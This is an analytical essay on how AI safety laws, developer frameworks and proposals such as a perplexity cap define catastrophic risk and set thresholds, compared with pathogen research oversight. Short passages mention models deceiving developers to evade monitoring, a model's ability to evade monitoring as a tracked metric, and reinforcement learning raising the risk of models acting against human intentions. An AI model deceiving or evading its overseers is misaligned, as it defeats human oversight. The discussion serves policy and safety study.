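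New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. The amendment that brought it into line with California's law, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same casualty and dollar figures and the same single-incident wording. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. So does a third law, from Illinois, whose definition Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical. Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit of each large developer, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. The audit requirement starts in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois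 Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

These laws apply to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, whether or not they could kill 50 people. This cut-off, called a compute threshold, stands in for a model's capability. It is an unstable stand-in because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this covers roughly five to eight companies.

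The casualty figure has little effect on which companies and models the law covers. An earlier analysis by the California State Assembly put the figure at more than 100 people, and a later one, from September 2025, put it at more than 50. Halving the number did not by itself bring any more companies or models under the law. The original New York bill, by contrast, had a second test of coverage, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* gives as more than $100 million in computing costs for training. Removing a test like that can change who has to comply.

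The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no casualty figure. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to areas such as public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition resembles the "significant negative societal consequences" in the US pathogen policy of July 2026 and has the same weakness, because nobody can calculate whether a given harm is significant enough. The EU law avoids most of this difficulty by presuming that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

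A July 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU law, fills in some of what the definition leaves open. It lists four risks that developers must always consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter must also define risk tiers for their models in terms of capabilities.

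OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, does give figures in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. As in Anthropic's policy, the triggers are capability thresholds. The framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each.

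| Rule | Harm that defines the risk | What activates the rule | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Substantial help with catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | Level 3 safeguards, and a pause if they are not ready |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | No figure: existential threats or destabilized global systems | Four capability thresholds | The company's planned safeguards for each threshold; the stricter safety argument is mostly a recommendation |
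| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Over $10^{26}$ training operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk assessments at release, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | The same as California | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours |
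| EU AI Act and code of practice | No figure: significant impact on the EU market through reach or foreseeable harm | High-impact capabilities, presumed above $10^{25}$ training operations | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | High or Critical capability in a tracked area | Sufficient safeguards before release, and during development at the Critical level |

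Most of these rules define the risk by a harm figure but use a proxy to trigger oversight. In California, for example, an AI developer has to add up computing operations. The pathogen policies differ because they make a judgement about severity part of the trigger. In 2017, a virologist had to consider whether the resulting pathogen was likely to be highly virulent in humans.

The proxy makes it easier to tell who is covered. Under P3CO, nobody could be sure how many institutions were doing work that met the definition, whereas Brookings can name most of the companies that fall under SB 53. The statute also instructs a state agency to review the definitions every year and to consider whether developers can tell *before* training a model that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. P3CO's phrase "highly virulent" does badly on all three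 criteria. A simple number matters more in a law than in grant conditions because courts may reject a prohibition that people can't understand, as Epstein warned about extending the pathogen rules to private laboratories.

A compute threshold has no direct connection with the harm that justifies it, so it covers powerful models that are harmless and misses small ones that are dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in the statute's findings, where they accepted that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future.

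SB 53 then returns to its severity definition by requiring a large developer to write down how it decides whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and what it does about one that has them. The state therefore uses computation to decide which companies to cover, but lets them set their own capability thresholds. They must follow the framework they publish, but the law sets no minimum safety standard for releasing a model. John Bailey's overview for AEI, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends this reliance on transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That may be so, but such a law is very different from the funding ban in the July 2026 pathogen policy.

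Severity can also trigger a duty to report after something has gone wrong. Developers in California must report harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. They must also report some much smaller events, including a loss of control that injures one person and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody is hurt.

The definitions of harm also differ. Fifty-one serious injuries would meet the threshold in California's SB 53, while OpenAI's figure starts in the thousands. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, explicitly declines to adopt SB 53's meaning, and handles its legal duties in separate documents. Two people discussing catastrophic risk from the same model could mean events that differ in size by a factor of a million.

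Several of the AI rules measure danger against a world without advanced AI. SB 53 excludes harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than another general-purpose model. Anthropic's 2023 policy left other companies' language models out of the comparison, and Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023 as one possible baseline. OpenAI's framework focuses on harm that is "net new" compared with what people could do without the most advanced AI.

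Gryphon ran into the same issue when almost every altered influenza virus seemed mild compared with the 1918 strain. If each new AI model only had to be no worse than its latest competitor, models could become steadily more dangerous without any of them appearing to add much risk. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it does not measure the total risk.

### When does a difference matter?

These similarities don't show that the pathogen rules are a good guide to AI. David Manheim, a researcher who has worked on both kinds of risk, thinks the rules are usually a bad one. Manheim's 2024 forum post, *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, calls the differences between the two "much more compelling than the analogies".

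Manheim's first difference is the attack surface. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change little, have evolved defenses and are heavily researched. AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure, the economy, political institutions or bodies, and few of these have been built to withstand it. The second difference is mitigation, for which public health has money, institutions and decades of practice, while most ideas for limiting harm from AI were still theoretical when Manheim wrote. The third is standards. Biologists had established rules for handling pathogens and reporting disease, while AI developers had no clear rules on what to report and no one to report it to.

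Commenters disputed parts of this. One pointed out that pathogens can also attack agriculture and ecosystems, harms that the US policy of July 2026 now covers. Another doubted that any immunologist would call the immune system well understood. Manheim replied that biologists at least have reliable, if expensive, ways to test whether something works, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it, and even deployment is a weak check.

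The comparison is also somewhat too favorable to biology. Manheim credits decades of effort with greatly reducing laboratory accidents, but this claim is hard to check because the United States has no single repository of such accidents. Some of the post is also out of date, since California now has an office that receives reports of AI incidents and a deadline for sending them. The earlier lack of such an office reflected how new the field was and was little evidence about AI itself.

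Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to judging an analogy by adding up similarities and differences. He argued that it makes no sense to ask whether the similarities between two men, Steve and David, are more compelling than the differences. They are nearly identical in cardiovascular physiology and probably quite different in their taste in movies. A difference can undermine a particular point someone makes with an analogy, but it can't count against the analogy in general.

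Manheim accepted that the title might have been too sweeping but defended the warning, because people do argue carelessly from one field to the other. Manheim strongly opposed general claims, such as that AI needs to be regulated "the way biological pathogens are." By the end, the two did not disagree much. Manheim was happy with narrow comparisons, for example that COVID-19 showed the need to act early against something that grows exponentially, and the original post had already allowed that similar strategies might sometimes be useful in both fields.

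Byrnes's argument about method is stronger than Manheim's, but Manheim is probably right about how people behave. Byrnes's point leads to a fairly simple test for severity-based oversight: a difference between pathogens and AI matters if the pathogen trigger relied on the feature that AI lacks.

Some large differences fail this test. Global health spending is far larger than spending on managing AI risk, but the trigger for enhanced pathogens required a definition and some reviewers, not a large health budget. It is also irrelevant that viruses are physical and AI models are software.

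The NSABB could define the danger by two traits, transmissibility and virulence, because any pathogen that causes a human pandemic has to spread between people and make them ill. If AI can cause a catastrophe by many unrelated routes, as Manheim argues, there may be no two traits that define its danger.

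## Can AI danger be reduced to a few measurable traits?

Nobody has yet reduced AI danger to a few measurable traits. AI developers have tried using a short list of dangerous abilities and, since November 2026, a single number, but neither can be used to estimate how much harm an AI system would cause. With pathogens, three traits are enough for a rough estimate of how many people a pandemic would kill: how easily the pathogen spreads, how often it kills the people it infects, and how well it evades the immunity people already have.

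### From three traits to a death toll

Suppose a new pathogen reaches a population in which nobody is immune, and each early case infects two other people on average. Epidemiologists call this average the basic reproduction number, or $R_0$. At first the number of new cases doubles with each round of infection. Growth then slows because infected people increasingly meet others who have already had the disease.

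If $z$ is the share of people who eventually catch the disease, and each of them exposes $R_0$ others, then the average person is exposed $R_0 z$ times over the whole epidemic. When exposures fall at random, a person's chance of having none is $e^{-R_0 z}$. The people with no exposures are the ones who never catch the disease, a share of $1-z$, so:

$$1 - z = e^{-R_0 z}$$

For $R_0 = 2$, the solution is about 0.80. In a world of 8 billion people, that means 6.4 billion infections, and if 1% of those people die, the toll is about 64 million. Halving the fatality rate halves the toll. Changes in spread and immunity have less obvious effects, as these invented cases show:

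| $R_0$ | Already immune | Share of infected who die | Eventually infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nobody | 1% | 80% | 64 million |
| 2 | Nobody | 0.5% | 80% | 32 million |
| 3 | Nobody | 1% | 94% | 75 million |
| 2 | A quarter | 1% | 44% | 35 million |
| 2 | Half | 1% | Almost nobody | Almost none |

In the last case, each infected person passes the disease to only one other on average, so the outbreak does not grow. A variant that fully evaded existing immunity would put the population back in the first row, which is why escape from immunity counts as a separate trait.

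The calculation is crude. It assumes that people mix at random, that nobody stays at home and that no drug or vaccine arrives in time, so it probably overstates the toll. But experts who disagree can use it to find out which number they disagree about and how much it matters. For example, raising $R_0$ from 2 to 3 increases the toll only from 64 million to 75 million, so disagreement over that number is no reason to skip a review.

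### Why AI has no such formula

Suppose one AI model solves 80% of the problems in a coding test and its successor solves 90%. There is no agreed formula for converting that gain, or a similar gain in persuasion, biology or planning, into deaths or financial losses.

Better data would only partly fix this, because the effect of a skill depends on who uses it and for what. A model good at finding flaws in a hospital's software could help a criminal shut the hospital down, or help its staff repair the flaws first. More of this skill could therefore mean more harm or less, whereas in the pandemic calculation a higher fatality rate always means more deaths.

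The range of targets makes AI danger even harder to reduce to a few measurable traits. Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* describes the attack surface of AI as nearly unlimited. Each target would need its own calculation, because a power grid, an election and a currency fail in different ways. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in the courts, have no measure comparable to a pathogen's reproduction number.

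Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion without discussing pathogens. They compare general-purpose AI with systems that perform one task, such as screening job applicants. Evaluators can check a screening system against known outcomes, test it only in the situations where it will be used, and repeat one another's results. They lose these advantages with a model that may also write children's stories, draft legal documents and fix code. Each use raises different concerns, and the uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computation it uses. Wang and colleagues consider these properties poor proxies for harm, and they argue that rules based on them apply broadly but accomplish little.

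An enhanced pathogen is more like the screening system than the general-purpose model, because it only infects hosts, and biologists know roughly what to measure.

Wang and colleagues would rather regulate the uses and effects of AI than the models themselves. This makes sense for hiring, where employers already have to obey discrimination law. It is less helpful against catastrophic misuse, because someone planning a mass killing will ignore rules about use. Regulators who want to prevent such misuse need to know something about the model beforehand.

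### Testing one domain at a time

The best reply is that oversight doesn't require a complete theory of AI danger. Developers can pick the few areas where a model might plausibly cause a catastrophe and test each one separately. OpenAI's framework and the EU's code of practice both start from a short list of such areas.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the method in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A developer sets its capability thresholds and then tests its models against them.

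A threat simulation, in which testers act out a large part of a feared scenario, is among the most direct tests. For a biological attack, testers might ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. If, hypothetically, 5% succeeded without the model and 15% with it, the model would have tripled their chances.

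Testing an AI in a specific domain gives evaluators a fair amount of the information biologists have. For biological threats, the pandemic calculation itself becomes useful again, because the harm would come from a pathogen. But a tripled success rate is a relative risk, and Gryphon's study of altered viruses showed how little one can learn from a relative risk without a baseline. Estimating expected deaths would also require knowing how many people would attempt an attack and how closely the simulation resembles a real one.

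Other domains are even harder to convert to a common measure. The damage from a cyberattack depends on which systems it hits and how quickly their owners repair them. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which causes no deaths by itself but could bring other dangers before anyone has prepared for them. A developer therefore has several results in different units and no way to add them together.

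This doesn't stop a trigger from working, since crossing any one threshold sets it off. Combinations of skills are a more serious problem. A model might fall below the threshold for cyberattacks and be only moderately persuasive, yet still help somebody knock a bank's website offline for an afternoon while spreading convincing rumors that the bank was failing. Together, the outage and the rumors could start a run that neither would have caused alone. Separate thresholds don't account for such combinations, whereas the pandemic calculation combines its traits automatically. Testers could add a test for bank runs, but ten skills make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, most of them harmless.

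Users keep finding new things to do with AI, so there are also bound to be uses that nobody thinks to test. Wang and colleagues call the link between tested capabilities and performance on particular real-world tasks "quite tenuous", partly because test questions are often very different from the work people give models. Test scores can therefore understate the danger, but a high score may also exaggerate it.

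Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that governance plans had given them. A forum post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, gives one reason. Developers justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below some limit. A model's failure on a hard test helps to show this, but a perfect score doesn't show how much more the model can do. The post suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved yet. Such tests would be hard enough, but open problems in mathematics have little in common with most of the harms on the developers' lists.

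Domain testing is still worth doing because it covers the dangers that experts currently fear most. But it relies on a list of specific dangers, much as the early pathogen rules named particular viruses. AI developers have no equivalent of the 2016 proposal, which described the traits that any pandemic pathogen would have.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

If developers could measure a model's general ability, they would not have to name every danger in advance. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies compare their models' general ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

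To calculate it, testers give the model text that was not in its training data and record the probability it assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. For $N$ pieces with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero. A model that gave each correct piece of text a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options, and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

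OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase and published the scores (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR). The scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to under 0.8 for the newest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

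Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

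Perplexity has one clear advantage over the compute thresholds in current laws because it reflects improvements in training methods as well as the amount of computation. This advantage matters more than outsiders had realized. In early December, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, the cut-off used by California and New York.

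Like a coding score, though, perplexity does not show how much harm a model could do. Stanciuc reports that successive drops came with fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open mathematical problems, but these links are clear only in hindsight. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If companies agreed to stop at 0.7, nobody could say what a model with that score would be able to do, let alone how many people it might harm.

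*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes in his essay. One is "detachment from actionable evaluations". The others are that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, that they ignore progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low they can go.

### Kaplan's reply

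Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used to show this. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests:

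| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, so a falling limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A safety limit needs an upper bound because its purpose is to rule out models that can do too much.

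Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, and the capability scores are Anthropic's own, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall. If the same is true at the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

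According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could worsen a model's perplexity without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a company builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, which would make its perplexity infinite and so satisfy any limit. An auditor would notice this trick, but detecting subtler versions might require reviewing the company's training methods and data. A virologist who wanted to avoid review could also skew a forecast, but could not make a virus look harmless through a similarly trivial change.

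Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Such a limit could therefore make the next model less capable but also less trustworthy than it would have been otherwise.

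Instead of a single cap, Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures. Lorica (2026) also argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance. Kaplan's short list is better suited to general danger than a list of weapons, but it still does not yield an estimate of harm.

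Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but would still adopt a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They want AI development to slow down immediately, so it doesn't trouble them much that the limit corresponds to no particular danger. A measure used to slow all development only has to track general ability roughly, and perplexity might do that tolerably well. But a severity-based trigger must separate the models that could cause a catastrophe from the ones that could not, and nobody has shown that perplexity can do this.

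### Where the pathogen traits fall short

The contrast with biology is real but easy to exaggerate. $R_0$ depends partly on the pathogen and partly on how people live and how often they meet. Nobody can measure it in humans for a pathogen that does not exist yet or exists only in a laboratory. The H5N1 experiments showed spread between laboratory mammals, whose bodies differ from ours, so such results are useful evidence about human transmission but do not measure it.

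This uncertainty matters a great deal if $R_0$ is close to 1, but little if it is clearly high. An outbreak dies out if $R_0$ is 0.9, but if it is 1.2, the same formula gives about 25 million deaths, assuming no immunity and 1% fatality. An animal experiment may well not distinguish these two cases.

The early trigger also used the traits in a way the calculation doesn't support. The 2017 guidance required a pathogen to be likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, but the death toll depends on the two together. With an $R_0$ of 3, a pathogen that killed only 0.5% of the people it infected would still cause about 38 million deaths. COVID-19 showed that a pathogen with fairly modest virulence can do great harm, and much of that harm, such as closed schools and lost work, would not appear in a count of deaths.

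The US policy of July 2026 also counts harm to farming, the economy and national security, which the three traits cannot describe. An economist could estimate the trade lost to a ruined harvest, but not by putting a human fatality rate into an epidemic formula. Officials have to judge directly whether these harms are grave enough.

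## Where should a threshold sit when AI capability grows continuously?

A threshold for AI should sit far enough below the feared level of capability that models under the threshold cannot reach that level before their next test. The necessary gap depends on how fast models improve and how accurately evaluators can measure their capabilities, and both are uncertain.

Pathogens vary in danger by degrees, just as AI varies in capability, so gradual change does not explain why a threshold is harder to set for AI. An infected person may pass a virus to 0.9 others on average, or 1.2, or 3, and a fatality rate can take any value from zero to 100%. Regulators still set thresholds for these traits, using words such as "highly" and "substantially". A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is similarly useful, even though a car at 51 is barely more dangerous than one at 49.

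Pathogen reviewers can work with an imprecise threshold because they assess a bounded project, read a proposal before work starts, and look for traits with a known connection to harm. Oversight continues after approval, but it still applies to an identified project. Under the U.S. government's 2026 policy, scientists must keep evaluating their work and halt it if the risk increases, and their institution must check the project at least once a year.

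Like a pathogen experiment, a large training run for general-purpose AI has a plan, a budget and a starting date, so a developer could submit a proposal for it. The proposal would be a much weaker forecast than a virologist's, because developers can't predict with much confidence which abilities a run will produce. Measurements of those abilities are linked to harm only in narrow domains, such as help with biological weapons, and even there the link is incomplete. It is also unclear when an AI project ends.

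### A model that keeps changing

A model's ability rises gradually during pretraining, and developers save copies along the way. Reinforcement learning then adds more ability, sometimes a great deal, as it did for OpenAI's o3, so a reviewer who looked only at pretraining could badly underestimate the finished model.

Other people can then fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning modifies a model that already works, and that people can do it without knowing how the developer built the original. They can also do it without the developer knowing their purpose.

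Tools raise a model's ability without further training. A model that can only write text may make mistakes in long calculations, but it can compute the answer if a user connects it to a program that runs code.

Users can also spend more computation when they run the model, by letting it work longer or try more often. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on one attempt in ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

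$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If a reviewer who allows a model one attempt at a task records a 10% chance of success, a user who can pay for 20 independent attempts and recognize a correct answer has an 88% chance of success with the same model.

A stored virus doesn't become more transmissible when someone buys a faster computer, but an AI model can become more capable when a user adds a tool or spends more on running it. A single review therefore can't settle the model's status. Reviewers could approve it with a particular set of tools and a particular budget, but their approval would lapse once a user exceeded either.

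### Why compute thresholds drift

A compute threshold seems to avoid these problems, since a developer can add up the training operations and compare the total with the number in the law. But the number stays fixed while developers learn to do more with each operation. If $C_0$ is the computation that a certain ability requires today, and better methods halve the requirement every $h$ years, then after $t$ years it requires:

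$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

Suppose the computation needed to train a model with a given ability halves every year ($h = 1$ year). An ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ in three years, so a legal threshold set to cover the first model with that ability would miss later models that were just as capable. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on part of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computation. A threshold based on training also does not count the computation used when people run the model.

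This drift is already visible. *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier in The Regulatory Review, cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an advanced downloadable model at lower cost than the leading American labs. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some state-of-the-art ones, also fall below the thresholds in California's and New York's laws.

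A compute threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more developers will train models above the threshold, including some whose models are far less capable than the best available at the time.

Legislators could lower the computation threshold every year or so, but to choose it well they would need to know how quickly training methods are improving, and companies treat much of that information as a trade secret. A lower threshold would also cover more small developers with harmless models. Wang and colleagues accept that computation and model size attract regulators because both are easy to define and measure. Computation is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must test their models, provided that somebody keeps updating the threshold, but a poor way to decide which models are dangerous.

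### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Even a well-placed threshold would give no warning if dangerous abilities arrived all at once. This looked like a serious possibility in 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The paper called these abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results.

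A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability $p^{20}$:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
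|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, while the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Many of the supposed jumps became smooth curves when the scores gave partial credit.

This explains the graphs well, but it is less reassuring for regulators than the word "mirage" suggests. A model that completes 18 steps is of little use to somebody who needs all 20 to work, so the sudden rise in the right-hand column may be the one that matters for harm. The explanation is still useful, because testers who score each step separately can see the rise coming.

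Since then, attention has shifted from jumps in single skills to the overall pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested which kind best predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Continuous growth can therefore speed up, so AI may reach a threshold sooner than expected if the threshold was set by extending the old trend.

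Scores on hard tests can also change quickly. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, was about 5% when the tier was launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Two tests 14 months apart would have recorded only the beginning and end of this rise. The tier also can't measure much further progress, because at most 2.4 points remain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they improve.

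Frazier wants regulators to concentrate on leaps, meaning abilities that let people do harm that was previously impossible or impractical. A model that let untrained people make biological weapons would count, but more convincing deepfakes would not, because they intensify an old problem. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it doesn't show where to put the threshold. Frazier admits that reasonable people might disagree about whether AI's ability to infer private facts is a leap or an intensification, and he calls the idea a guide rather than a rigid classification. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 15% is hard to classify for the same reason, since nobody can say at what percentage a harm becomes practical.

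### Ninety days

Under the 2026 pathogen policy, the independent review body should finish each review within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days for urgent cases. This is a modest delay for a virus experiment that may last years, but AI models change much more than such an experiment does over the same review period.

One benchmark, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), measures how efficiently AI models use computation on eight open-ended problems in AI research, compared with human experts. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while another AI system, the same one for every model, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computation on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same problems to 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best attempt on each as the baseline. A model that matches the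 baseline's score with half the computation counts as twice as efficient.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Efficiency among the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

At that pace, the leading models would become twice as efficient during one 90-day review. Across the interval, their efficiency would multiply by between 1.5 and 3.4, and on the older trend by only about 1.16.

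The comparison illustrates a mismatch in timing but does not measure danger. TasteVal tests how well a model designs experiments, and a model that is twice as good at this is not twice as likely to hurt anyone. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, which much real research lacks. When the amount of computation used is ignored, the models' final scores show no acceleration and have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. As in the argument over emergent abilities, progress in the same runs looks sudden or steady depending on the measure.

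Release dates show the same mismatch without relying on a benchmark. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) lists four versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus released between 16 April and 22 September 2026. If a 90-day review of the first, Opus 4.7, had begun on its release date, it would have ended on 15 July. By then its successor had been out for seven weeks, and the next model came out nine days later.

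A 90-day review would be as protective as a regulator wanted if the developer had to wait for the result before releasing a model, though the developer would have to bear the delay. But a review that runs alongside releases will usually finish after the company has replaced the model being reviewed.

Outside testing of AI is currently much quicker and narrower than the pathogen review is supposed to be. Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test its capabilities, and used five tasks. METR examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not set out to verify the company's compliance with any threshold.

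### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's November 2026 decision is the clearest case so far of a company applying a threshold to continuously growing AI capability. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and a company that looks only for complete automation can miss when it is crossed. METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate the research before it could do all of it.

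Under Anthropic's policy, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not think Claude Mythos 5.2 was close to this. The other way to meet the threshold is for models to improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline pace, plausibly due in large part to automation. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

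Even "doubling" was ambiguous, and Anthropic revised the wording after readers noticed that it could refer either to the pace of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers. The pace of progress may not double when productivity does, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to finish their experiments.

Anthropic's reports to investors show why it might want to rely on forecasts. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, relying on a forecast rather than on what it had observed from current models. Benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late.

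For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

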